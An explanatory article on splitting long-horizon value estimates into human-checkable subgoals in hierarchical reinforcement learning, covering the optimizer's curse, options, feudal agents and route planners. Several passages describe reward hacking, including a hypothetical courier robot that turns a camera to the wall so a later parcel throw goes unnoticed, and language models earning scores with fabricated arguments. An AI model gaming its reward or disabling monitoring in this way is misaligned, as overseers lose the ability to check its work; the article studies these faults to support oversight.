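# Splitting a long-horizon value estimate into subgoals that people can check

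## What is a long-horizon value estimate, and why split it into subgoals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from numerical rewards. Researchers have used it to train Go programs, robots and, more recently, language models that browse the web and call software tools. On a long task the reward may arrive only at the end, so the agent needs a way to judge its progress before then. Many methods use a learned forecast of future reward, but people find it hard to tell when the forecast is wrong. Hierarchical reinforcement learning breaks the task into subgoals, which are states or conditions to reach on the way to the final goal. A person can often judge a subgoal without being able to judge the whole plan.

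### A courier in ten rooms

Suppose a robot carries a parcel through ten rooms to a delivery desk 100 steps away. Each room takes ten steps to cross and ends at a doorway, and the tenth doorway opens onto the desk. Most rooms also have other exits, which lead to detours. The robot's *state* is its full situation, including its position, whether the parcel is still in the tray, how much charge remains, and who is in the way. An *action* is one step in some direction. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action, here 1 at the desk and 0 everywhere else.

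A *discount factor*, written γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward n steps away is multiplied by 0.99ⁿ. The *return* is the sum of all rewards weighted this way, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₙ is the reward n steps from now. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a discount factor of 1 − 1/T as an expected lifetime on the order of T steps, so 0.99 suits a task of about 100 steps. That number of steps is the *horizon*.

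The *value function* gives, for each state, the average return from there under a given policy. For a courier that never strays, the value is 0.37 at the start, 0.40 at the first doorway, 0.61 at the fifth and 0.90 at the ninth. A real robot has only estimates of these values, which it usually learns by bootstrapping. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state it has left towards the reward just received plus 0.99 times its estimate for the state it has reached. Information about the desk spreads backwards through the rooms in this way, and so do errors. At the start, a two-step detour lowers the true value only from 0.366 to 0.359, so an error of 0.01 is enough to hide it.

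### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose three doorways lead out of the first room, and the route through each has a true value of 0.37. The robot estimates their values as 0.43, 0.32 and 0.36, which average to exactly 0.37. But it takes the doorway with the highest estimate, which is 0.06 too high. Training on new data would change the errors, but the robot would still tend to choose the doorway whose value it overestimated most.

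This does no harm when the routes are equal. But if one doorway leads to a twenty-step detour with a true value of 0.30 and an estimate of 0.40, and the direct route has a true value of 0.37 and an estimate of 0.35, the robot takes the detour because its estimate is higher.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three alternatives are each worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 (reprinted in *Optimizer's curse*). With thirty alternatives, the overestimate grows to about two standard deviations (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*).

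In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound on the bias for reinforcement learning. If m actions have the same true value, and the estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For the three equal doorways, this bound is 0.03, and the actual excess is 0.06. The proof holds whatever the source of the errors. An equal overestimate everywhere would be harmless because it would leave the ranking unchanged, but in practice errors vary from state to state. In six Atari games plotted in the paper, a standard agent's estimates ended well above the returns it earned, and in the two most extreme cases its scores dropped when the overestimates began.

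Their remedy uses one set of estimates to pick the action and a second set to evaluate it. This helps only partly, because the second set is a delayed copy of the first and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two estimators on separate batches of experience. This reduced the overestimates further and beat the older method on 47 of 57 Atari games.

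### Why nobody notices

A person has little chance of catching such an error on a long task. The estimate at the first doorway is a single number about an event 90 steps away. Suppose the policy delivers on 80 per cent of runs but the estimate implies 90 per cent. A person would need to watch about sixty full runs to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, and by then training will have changed the policy and therefore the true value.

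Errors in a long-horizon value estimate are also hard to see in the training curve. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, built a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a line. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. One agent bootstrapped from its value estimate one step ahead, and another from its estimate 64 steps ahead. Training minimises the gap between each estimate and its target, and this gap was similar for both agents. But the one-step agent's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the end.

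Value estimates for language models have the same problem. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that value networks trained on mathematical reasoning barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated household chores and online shopping. They stopped the agent partway, sampled several possible actions, continued the task to the end several times from each, and compared the results with the value function's ranking. The ranking was better than chance near the end of a task but close to chance far from it. The training method in both papers takes no explicit maximum, but it makes an action more likely when its estimated advantage is high, so overestimating an action's advantage still makes that action more likely. Rerunning from the middle is also fairly easy with text, because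 one can feed the partial text back in, but it is harder with a robot delivering a parcel.

### What splitting changes

Subgoals can reduce the bias that accumulates through bootstrapping. If every bootstrapping update adds the same small upward bias, b, then over 100 one-step updates the biases add up, after discounting, to about 63b at the start. If the courier instead updates once per doorway, ten times in all, they add up to less than 7b. The equal-bias assumption favors the longer jumps, but the direction of the difference agrees with what Park and colleagues measured.

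Park and colleagues also tested four harder simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded transitions for each. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and in their tests, making the networks up to 35 times larger was not enough on its own. Methods that shortened the horizon did much better. Of these, only SHARSA had non-trivial success on all four tasks. It learns values over multi-step jumps and has one policy propose subgoals for another to reach. It still did not master every task, and they say that using two levels only reduces the build-up of error.

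SHARSA's subgoals came from recorded data, and nobody wrote or checked them. Splitting can therefore be useful even without human oversight, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. Explicit subgoals are already used with language models. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 12-billion-parameter model for intermediate milestones on website tasks and raised its success rate from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent.

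For the courier robot, getting from one doorway to the next becomes a ten-step problem. Hierarchical methods represent these stretches in various ways, for instance as options, which are sub-policies with rules for where they may start and when they stop. The robot still needs a value function to choose each doorway, and we call that function's output the *top-level estimate*. At this level the robot makes ten decisions instead of the 100 it made without subgoals, but the estimate still has to predict the outcome of the whole delivery, and the robot still picks the option with the highest of several noisy values.

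### A bad forecast and a bad target

In the examples so far, the reward was correct and the estimate was wrong, but an estimate can also be accurate when the reward is wrong. Suppose the building manager wants an intact parcel on the desk, but the robot gets its reward when a scanner at the tenth doorway reads the label. A robot that throws the parcel past the scanner from five steps away collects its reward after 95 steps, so throwing has a value of 0.385, against 0.366 for carrying. An estimate of 0.385 for throwing is then accurate, and more data won't lower it, even though the manager gets a broken vase.

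The gap between what an estimate promises and what the designer gets thus has two parts:

(estimate − real worth) = (estimate − average measured return) + (average measured return − real worth)

More data, a second estimator or a shorter horizon can reduce the first bracket, the error in the estimate. Only changing the reward or what the robot may do can reduce the second, the error in the objective. The designer can tell the two errors apart by comparing the measured reward with the forecast. If the reward falls short, the estimate was inaccurate. If it matches the forecast and the designer is still unhappy, the objective was wrong.

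In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues define the second fault precisely, calling two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. No such reversal is possible if the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom. Such safe simplifications are rare, because once every randomised policy is allowed, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The definition is strict because two reward functions count as hackable whenever a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never find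 it.

Hard optimisation makes both faults worse. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) names four mechanisms behind it, two of which apply to the courier. In the *regressional* case, the only problem is that the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as with the three doorways, and a statistical correction would help if we could compute it. In the *extremal* case, optimisation pushes into a range where the correlation no longer holds, as when the courier throws parcels and a scanned label no longer goes with an intact parcel as it does in ordinary deliveries.

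*Reward hacking* means getting high measured reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Throwing the parcel is an example, but taking an overrated detour is not, because the detour earns less reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) includes behaviour the designer would object to *if they understood* it, which covers hacks that nobody spots. It also singles out *multi-step reward hacking*, which needs at least two steps, none of which would succeed alone. For example, a courier might turn a corridor camera to the wall in room two, then throw the parcel in room ten, where a working camera would have prevented it from getting the reward. Long tasks leave more room for such sequences, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) points out that many evaluations still use short tasks.

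### Where a person can step in

Subgoals let people intervene at four points. A model may stand in for a person, so *checker* means the person or model that approves a subgoal or judges whether the agent reached it.

The earliest is writing the list. If the building manager leaves the loading dock off the list of permitted doorways, the top-level estimate can never send the robot there, however much it overrates the dock. It can still send the robot to overrated doorways that are on the list. A short list also weakens the optimizer's curse. In the illustration above, going from thirty alternatives to three cuts the expected disappointment from about 2 standard deviations to 0.85, provided that whoever wrote the list did not choose its entries using the same noisy estimates.

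A checker can also approve the next subgoal before the robot sets off. *Approval* here means a forecast of how useful an action will be, which the agent receives as reward before anyone sees the outcome. This adds a second opinion with different errors, but also the checker's own limits. Farquhar and colleagues recall the 37th move of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and only later called it brilliant, so a checker would presumably have rejected it during the game.

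A *completion test* is the rule, sensor or judgement used to decide whether the robot has reached a subgoal. A *milestone* is a subgoal that someone tests and records or rewards. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) relies on observable changes, such as a simulated kitchen reporting that an object is now hot. Wang and colleagues had a larger language model judge each subgoal in their website tasks. Every completion test covers only part of the *exit state*, which is the agent's full situation when a subgoal ends. For example, a doorway sensor can detect that the robot has arrived, but not that its parcel is wet or its battery is nearly flat.

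Finally, a person can judge how the robot reached the doorway. One robot may wait for a visitor to pass while another shoves the visitor aside, yet both trip the same sensor after ten steps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent problem in language models, where a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same score if a program checks only the final answer. Judging the route catches this, but it takes the most work of the four because someone again has to look at all 100 steps, though only ten at a time.

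When people write the list of subgoals or approve the next one, they limit which subgoals the agent can choose using its top-level estimate. When they test whether the agent reached a subgoal or judge the route it took, they affect the reward it earns. If reaching a subgoal earns reward, the objective also changes, and splitting could backfire. A robot whose value estimate was inaccurate but aimed at the right goal may end up accurately estimating the value of passing checks, which is the wrong goal.

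The central question is whether checked subgoals limit the damage that a flawed top-level estimate can do, or only change what the agent learns to exploit. If they limit the damage, the worst a bad estimate can do is make the agent choose poorly among acceptable doorways, and the loss should stay small even as the agent gets better at optimising. But a stronger agent should pass more of its checks while the parcels arrive in no better condition if the subgoals only give it something else to exploit.

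## How do options turn a long task into a few large choices?

The damage a flawed top-level estimate can do depends partly on how often the agent uses it. The courier can keep to ten choices per delivery only if it finishes each option it starts, but the best-known theorem about options gives it a reason to stop some of them early.

### A start set, a sub-policy and a stopping rule

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a triple (I, π, β). The start set I contains the states in which the agent may choose the option. The sub-policy π picks the actions while the option runs. The stopping rule β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. In their example of opening a door, the option can start when a door is present, its sub-policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and it stops when the door is open. A single action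 counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer options in the same way.

For the courier, an option called "ninth doorway" might start anywhere in room nine, steer towards the doorway, and stop there. A careful designer would add other reasons to stop. Sutton and colleagues mention time limits, and unexpected events that take the robot outside the range its sub-policy can handle.

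Agents usually run options by *call-and-return*, which means they choose an option, follow it until its stopping rule ends it, and then choose again. The underlying task is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If an agent chooses only among a fixed set of options and runs each to its end, it faces a *semi-Markov* decision process, in which each choice can last a varying number of steps. Standard MDP planning and learning methods also work for this process with small changes.

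### The Bellman equation over options

To compare options, the agent needs two forecasts for each one. The reward model R is the average discounted reward that option o collects when it starts in state s and lasts k steps:

R(s, o) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁]

The transition model P covers where the option ends and how long it takes to get there:

P(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × (probability that o ends in s′ after exactly k steps)

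P is smaller than an ordinary probability because it includes the discount for delay. An option that is certain to reach a doorway in ten steps has a P of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. A Bellman equation links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Over options, it reads:

V(s) = maxₒ [R(s, o) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

Suppose the courier stands at the eighth doorway, about to enter room nine, and has two options. One crosses to the ninth doorway, which takes ten steps, or fifteen on the one run in five when a visitor is in the way. The other leaves through a side exit four steps away, which opens onto a service corridor 22 steps from the desk. Neither option ends at the desk, so R is 0 for both.

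| Option | P | V where it ends | P × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth doorway | 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.99¹⁵ = 0.896 | 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 | 0.810 |
| Side exit | 0.99⁴ = 0.961 | 0.99²² = 0.802 | 0.770 |

The courier should cross the room. But if it overestimates the value of the service corridor at 0.85, the side exit scores 0.817 and the courier chooses that exit instead.

A person can check P much more easily than V, because P concerns at most fifteen steps in one room. Timing fifty crossings would be enough to estimate P to within about 0.005. V still covers the rest of the delivery, but options separate out the part that is short enough to measure.

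Options also speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of four rooms, where each room had two options, one leading to each of its hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of updates gave every state an accurate value. With single actions, accurate values spread by only one cell per round. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner needed single actions as well, because none of the hallway options ended there.

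An agent restricted to a set of options can do no better than the best plan made from that set, which may be worse than the best plan overall. But if the agent's models of the options are correct, its plan is guaranteed to achieve its predicted value.

### What a person can read in an option

An option's start set and stopping rule can be plain statements about the world. A building manager who knows nothing about neural networks can read "starts in room nine, stops at the ninth doorway" and object to it. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) compare the forces at a robot's joints, which are hard to interpret, with skills such as "reach the stairs", which people can follow and correct. They also warn that not every hierarchical method produces interpretable behaviour.

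The sub-policy is harder to read, since it is usually a neural network. Learning methods that work only at the level of whole options treat them as what Sutton and colleagues call "opaque indivisible units", using only the states where an option started and ended, the time it took and the reward it collected. Watching the option run helps, but only for the states in which someone watched it. Abel (2020) points out in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that a single option can encode several unrelated behaviours, so an option that carries the parcel gently in room two may do something quite different in room seven.

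An option with a clear stopping rule can still end in very different states. Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let the user draw doorway regions as subgoals, and give the example of a robot that cannot drive backwards. Moving on to the next room is easy if the robot faces one way in the doorway and much harder if it faces the other. A planner that treats both cases as "at the doorway" has the wrong transition model, and its plan is no longer guaranteed to perform as predicted.

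The manager could use the next option's start set to catch this, by requiring the courier to face the next room with the parcel in its tray before it starts crossing. But someone has to write or learn that condition, and researchers often leave it out. According to Klissarov and colleagues, many methods let options start anywhere and stop after a fixed number of steps. A checker can't use either rule to work out where an option should start or end.

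### Dropping an option halfway

Under call-and-return, the courier cannot change course in the middle of a room. Suppose it is three steps into room nine when a trolley blocks the way for twenty steps. If it carries on, it will reach the desk in 37 steps, which is worth 0.689. If it turns to the side exit, now five steps away, it will get there in 27, which is worth 0.762.

Sutton and colleagues proposed letting the agent interrupt an option o in state s when the value of continuing it, Q(s, o), is less than the value of choosing again, V(s). Their interruption theorem covers any MDP, any set of options and any policy that chooses among them based on the current state. If the agent interrupts options only under this condition, its true value is at least as high in every state as before, and strictly higher in any state from which it has some chance of interrupting an option.

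The proof changes one option at a time. It first compares the old behaviour with a version that may drop its first option early and then goes back to the old policy. The two are identical on runs with no interruption. On the other runs, the new version's expected value at the interruption is V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o), so it cannot be worse on average. The same argument then applies to the second option, the third and so on.

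Interrupting an option before it finishes can save many steps. In one simulation, a robot had to cross an open space using options that each led straight to a landmark. It took 600 steps when it visited every landmark on its route and 474 when it could interrupt options to cut corners. The best possible path took 425. In another simulation, a sliding mass took over 200 steps when it had to nearly stop at a halfway point, and 121 when it did not.

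However, the theorem assumes that Q and V are the true values, and the courier has only estimates. Suppose entering a storeroom is also a permitted option, because the courier sometimes collects parcels there. Halfway across room nine, the courier passes the storeroom door. Carrying on is worth 0.860 and entering is worth 0.70, but the courier estimates entering at 0.90. Under call-and-return this error is harmless, because the courier never consults its top-level estimate mid-room. With interruption, it consults that estimate at the door and so enters the storeroom.

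Interruption also gives the estimate many more chances to be wrong. If each comparison had an independent 1 per cent chance of favouring a bad option, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 10 per cent over ten choices and 63 per cent over a hundred. This exaggerates the difference, since errors in neighbouring states tend to be alike, and a robot that checks at every step can also correct an earlier mistake. But a checker who approved "ninth doorway" would have approved only the first step towards it, because the robot could then switch to another option. Sutton and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the agent switches to the highest-valued option at every step, as in the "polling" version of MAXQ, a related hierarchical method. The agent still uses options to compute values, but it is no longer committed to following any of them to the end.

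The agent can keep some of the benefit by reconsidering only every few steps. Klissarov and colleagues adjust that interval to move between full commitment and constant revision. The agent can also switch only when the gap between the estimated values is large enough. The theorem still holds in this case, because it does not require the agent to interrupt at every opportunity. If no estimate is off by more than ε, a gap of more than 2ε guarantees that switching is truly better, though on a long task nobody knows ε. In the storeroom example, the gap is 0.04 and the error is 0.20, so this rule would have kept the courier on its path.

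A simpler remedy is to write the exceptions into the stopping rule. A rule such as "Stop at the ninth doorway, or if something blocks the way for five steps" would deal with the trolley without consulting the top-level estimate during the crossing, and a person can read it in advance. But it covers only the problems its author thought of, while interruption can respond to anything that changes the estimated values.

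### Do learned options end at places people recognise?

Writing options by hand takes work, so researchers have long tried to let agents learn them. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, trained the sub-policies, the stopping rules and the choice among options together, using only the reward for the task. The designer specified the number of options but no subgoals, and every option could start in any state. Their update makes an option more likely to stop in states where its value is below the average value of choosing again. Both *The Option-Critic Architecture* and *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) point out that this is a gradual, learned form of interruption.

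In a four-room grid like the one above, the learned options tended to stop near the doorways, although no one had told the agent that doorways mattered. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than agents that used only single actions. This is encouraging for oversight, but the options stopped near doorways because this helped the agent earn reward, and a small grid has few other landmarks.

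Options trained this way often degenerate. Klissarov and colleagues describe two common outcomes, in which either every option shrinks to a single step or one option runs for the whole episode. Either way, a checker has nothing useful to approve. Single actions are enough to solve any MDP, so the task reward alone does not favor keeping options long.

The usual remedy is a *deliberation cost*, a penalty for switching. With a penalty of 0.05, the courier would learn to abandon a crossing only where choosing again looked better by more than 0.05. This would also keep small errors in the estimates from causing a switch, but someone has to set the penalty, and the right size varies with the task.

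Long options are not necessarily readable, however. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applies the option-critic with a deliberation cost inside gpt-oss-20b, an open language model. Each of the model's layers contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, or piece of text. An option here is the set of experts that a layer may use. Training cut the rate of switching between sets from over 50 per cent to below 5 per cent, while the model kept up to 90 per cent of its original accuracy. This saves memory, as intended, but a checker would learn very little from a list of permitted experts about what the model will write next.

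Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built Wayfarer, an agent that learns options from the game screen. It looks for features that change slowly as it plays, and learns two options for each, one to increase it and one to decrease it. On ten of the hardest Atari games, learning options multiplied the agent's median score by 2.51 after 100 million frames. It multiplied the interquartile mean, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the results, by 1.44.

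Some of these options do things that people can recognise. In the detective game *Private Eye*, one option led the investigator to a gun, a key item that takes about 600 correct single actions to reach. But the researchers had to switch off the stopping rule to see this. Normally, each Wayfarer option has the same fixed probability of ending at every step, so the gun-fetching option can stop anywhere along the way. A checker could therefore describe where the option tends to go but could not test whether it had finished.

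Wayfarer's options also change during training because the features they are based on change. Lintunen and Machado note that a useful behaviour may stop being available through the option that once produced it, so approval of an option early in training may not be meaningful later. The agent seems to rely on options mainly in unfamiliar parts of a game and to return to single actions as it learns those parts, so a smaller share of its decisions may be readable as it improves.

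Researchers can train for recognisable endings more directly. Klissarov and colleagues describe a variant of the option-critic that trains the stopping rule to make the final state as predictable as possible. They also describe MaestroMotif, a method in which a language model writes the start and stop rules as program code. MaestroMotif learned to play *NetHack*, a complex dungeon game, with neural networks as sub-policies. A person can read and correct its rules before training starts, although the sub-policies remain opaque. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends using language models to make learned controllers easier to interpret, not to replace them.

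Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026) put performance first in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They learn options from recorded behaviour, which they cut into segments of equal length. An encoder turns the first and last states of each segment into a list of numbers, which serves as the option. Lower-level value estimates push the encoder to separate targets that call for different actions, and higher-level estimates push it to merge segments that have the same effect. Moving two metres down a maze can then be the same option wherever the robot is. The method had some success on simulated tasks where every other method they tested failed completely, and similar movements formed clusters that people could make sense of.

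For a checker, this design has two drawbacks. The segments have a fixed length only in training. In use, the top level chooses a new option at every step, so the agent is never committed to an option for longer than one step. Training also favors an encoder that drops any difference that does not affect reward. If a wet parcel earns as much as a dry one and calls for the same actions, the option may not distinguish between them, even though the building manager would. SHARSA, the method from Park and colleagues, uses the complete target state as its option, which is clumsier for learning but keeps the details that a checker might want to see.

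## How do feudal agents and goal-conditioned value functions set subgoals?

Someone has to write or train each option before an agent can choose it. An agent has far more to choose from if any state can serve as a subgoal and one policy can head for whichever state is chosen. In such agents, a *manager* picks the subgoals and a *worker* picks the actions that lead to them. The manager makes the top-level value estimate. People can check its choices only if they can read the subgoals, which are often just lists of numbers.

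### Paying the worker for obedience

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) arranges an agent as a hierarchy in which each manager sets tasks for the level below and answers to the level above. Under its rule of *reward hiding*, a manager rewards its worker for reaching the subgoal, whether or not this serves the manager's own goal. Suppose the courier's manager sends its worker to the ninth doorway. The worker gets its reward for arriving there even if the parcel should have gone the other way, and it gets nothing for finding a quicker route to the desk that misses the doorway. The worker can therefore become good at crossing rooms before any parcel has reached the desk.

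Their other rule, *information hiding*, limits each level to the detail it needs for its own choices. The manager observes which room the courier is in but not where in the room, and the worker receives a doorway to reach but not the reason for reaching it. The manager still needs a test of whether the worker reached the doorway and some measure of the resources the trip used.

Reward hiding makes faults easier to locate. If the courier misses the doorway, the worker failed. If it reaches the doorway but the delivery still fails, the fault lies in the manager's choice or the completion test. A worker that earns reward only at doorways also has no incentive to fool the scanner at the desk, though it may learn to fool the doorway sensor. But the worker carries out bad orders as well as good ones, so nothing below the manager corrects a flawed top-level estimate.

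Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they repeatedly divided into quarters. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search of the current one. The feudal agent was slower than an ordinary one at first, because it wasted moves on impossible orders, but it later found the goal much faster. When the goal moved, the feudal agent was slow to stop searching the old location, but then found the new one quickly. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune either agent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

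The division into regions also caused mistakes, and at one square the agent learned to go north when south was better. Dayan and Hinton were more worried that the future can depend on details the manager does not see, which can make its problem impossible to solve. If the courier's manager sees only room numbers, a wet parcel in room nine looks the same as a dry one, and the manager cannot learn to avoid the room with the leaking roof.

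### One value function for every goal

A *goal-conditioned value function*, V(s, g), gives the return to expect from state s when the goal is g. If each of 1,000 states can also be a goal, there are a million pairs, too many to learn one at a time. Researchers therefore train one neural network, called a *universal value function approximator*, that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. It can estimate the value of pairs that never came up in training, which is useful, but some of its worst errors occur on those pairs.

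The usual reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. Without discounting, a courier ten steps from a doorway can do no better than a return of −10. In general, the value of the goal itself is 0, and every other state satisfies

V(s, g) = −1 + max V(s′, g)

where s′ ranges over the states one step away. Writing d for −V turns this into d(s, g) = 1 + min d(s′, g), which is the rule for the shortest path. So the best achievable V is minus the distance to the goal in steps, or minus the average number of steps where chance plays a part. An overestimated value is now an underestimated distance. The courier's earlier reward of 1 at the desk carries the same information, since its starting value of 0.99¹⁰⁰ also reveals that the desk is 100 steps away.

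A courier that sets out for the ninth doorway but ends up in the storeroom receives a reward of −1 at every step and learns little about reaching the doorway. *Hindsight relabelling* changes the recorded goal afterwards from "ninth doorway" to "storeroom", so the same steps become a successful trip. Every state along the way can also serve as a goal, so one failed run provides many examples of success.

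Relabelling only works if a program can apply the completion test, because nobody could judge millions of relabelled trips. It also trains the worker to reach any place it has visited, including a loading dock that the building manager would never approve. Whoever controls the choice of subgoals is then solely responsible for keeping the robot away from the dock.

### Directions, poses and pictures

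*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) applied the feudal idea to neural networks that play Atari games. A network compresses the game screen into a list of numbers, which is a point in a *latent space*, and the manager's subgoal is a direction in that space. The worker earns a bonus for moving the state in this direction, averaged over the last ten steps, which ranges from −1 for moving the opposite way to 1 for perfect alignment. If the next ten steps turn out better than the manager predicted, training shifts the manager's subgoal towards the direction in which the state moved.

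Nobody can read such a subgoal when the manager issues it. The researchers interpreted the subgoals afterwards by searching the rest of the game for the frame that best matched each direction. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the matches clustered at sensible waypoints, two of which were close to a ladder and a key that other researchers had specified by hand as subgoals. This is encouraging, but the method needs frames from the agent's future, so a checker could not use it to approve a subgoal in advance. It also returns a frame even when none fits well.

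Their worker does not follow strict reward hiding either, because it earns the game's reward as well as the bonus. A version whose worker earned only the bonus did worse than the full agent, though better than several other variants. A worker with both rewards may ignore a subgoal when the game gives more reward for something else, so approving the manager's subgoal would not guarantee that the worker pursues it.

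Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used raw states as subgoals instead. The manager of their agent, HIRO, sets a target change in the robot's position and joints, and the worker's reward is minus the distance between the result and the target. The researchers could draw each subgoal as a target pose in the scene, so people could read it before the robot moved. Simulated four-legged robots trained this way succeeded in 99 per cent of runs in a maze, 92 per cent when they had to push a block aside, and 66 per cent when they had to use one as a bridge. The researchers' own reconstruction of FeUdal Networks scored zero on all three tasks. They suggest raw states worked better because the worker gets a useful reward from the start, before any network has learned a good latent space.

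A person can read a subgoal and still misjudge it. In the block-pushing task, a robot that heads straight for its target pushes the block into its own path, so it has to go left around the block first. A checker who approved only poses closer to the target would reject this correct move.

HIRO's readability also depends on measurements that many robots lack. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that HIRO did poorly with only simulated distance sensors, and that access to the robot's true position was critical to its success. HIRO's training log also doesn't reliably preserve the manager's original subgoals. Because the worker keeps changing, an old subgoal may no longer produce the same behaviour, so HIRO replaces it with whichever of ten candidates would make the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions. An auditor would need a separate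 copy of the original subgoals.

In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried to get readable subgoals from camera images alone. Their agent, Director, learns a *world model*, a network that compresses images into 1,024 numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. Every eight steps, the manager picks one of about 17 million codes, which a second network expands into a target for the worker. The world model can turn this target into an image for people to look at.

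Many of these images make sense. In a maze, they showed a coloured wall to walk towards and then the object that gave the reward. In *Crafter*, a survival game, they showed an inventory with more wood in it and, at nightfall, a cave to hide in. The worker earned reward only for matching its targets, as Dayan and Hinton had proposed. Director still learned all four mazes, including three that the agents without a hierarchy failed to learn.

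But the image can leave out part of the subgoal. When Director controlled a walking figure, the images showed it leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the manager's target probably also included high speed, which a still image cannot show. Similarly, a courier's manager might set the subgoal of reaching the ninth doorway at a run, but a person checking the image would see only the doorway.

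The subgoals are also too frequent for anyone to approve. The maze robot acts 50 times a second and Director replaces the subgoal every eight steps, so a one-minute episode contains 375 subgoals. Director does this whether or not the worker has reached the current subgoal, and it often picks targets that would take much more than eight steps to reach. An image therefore shows where the robot is heading, but people can't treat it as a milestone and check that the robot reached it. Later in training, the maze manager chose fewer intermediate targets because the worker could reach more distant ones, which leaves longer stretches between the images. Hafner and colleagues say that the images may help people audit failures afterwards and, in some situations, intervene, if someone or something can monitor them.

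### A shortcut that does not exist

A manager can also be an ordinary route planner. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) took images that their agent had already seen, estimated the distance between each pair with a goal-conditioned value function, and searched for the shortest route through them. Each subgoal is an image of a place the agent has been, so a person can recognise it.

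The estimated distances can still be wrong. Suppose the second and eighth doorways have matching grey doors and posters. They are 60 steps apart, but the courier's network estimates 4 because their images are nearly identical. All its other estimates are correct, including 100 steps for the full route.

| Stretch | Learned distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start to second doorway | 20 | 20 |
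| Second doorway to eighth | 4 | 60 |
| Eighth doorway to desk | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 100 |

The planner picks this route because 44 is less than 100. At the second doorway, the courier tries to reach a place it expects to be four steps away, and it may wander around the doorway until its battery runs out. Eysenbach and colleagues call such an error a "wormhole". This is the optimizer's curse again, because a search for the shortest route favours distances the network has underestimated. With 1,000 stored images there are about a million distances, so an error rate of one in 100,000 would still leave about ten wormholes.

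A checker who approved subgoals one at a time would miss this mistake, because both doorways are on the permitted list and the mistake is in the link between them. Someone with a floor plan would see that a robot can't cross six rooms in four steps, and someone without one could send the robot across and time it. Checking the links as well as the subgoals is therefore worthwhile.

Eysenbach and colleagues guarded against errors in the network's distance estimates in three ways. They discarded every link longer than a set limit, because the network is least reliable over long distances. They made the network predict a probability for each possible distance, with a final category for "this far or further", because an ordinary network cannot represent the infinite distance to an unreachable place. They also trained several networks separately and combined their predictions.

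Suppose three networks estimate the distance between the two doorways at 4, 52 and 62 steps. The average is about 39, so the false route still looks shorter than the true one, at 79 steps against 100. But a limit of 15 steps per link rules out the false route, because the link between the doorways is now too long. The limit alone would not rule it out if a single network estimated 4 steps. If the doorways look so alike that all three networks predict 4, none of these defences works.

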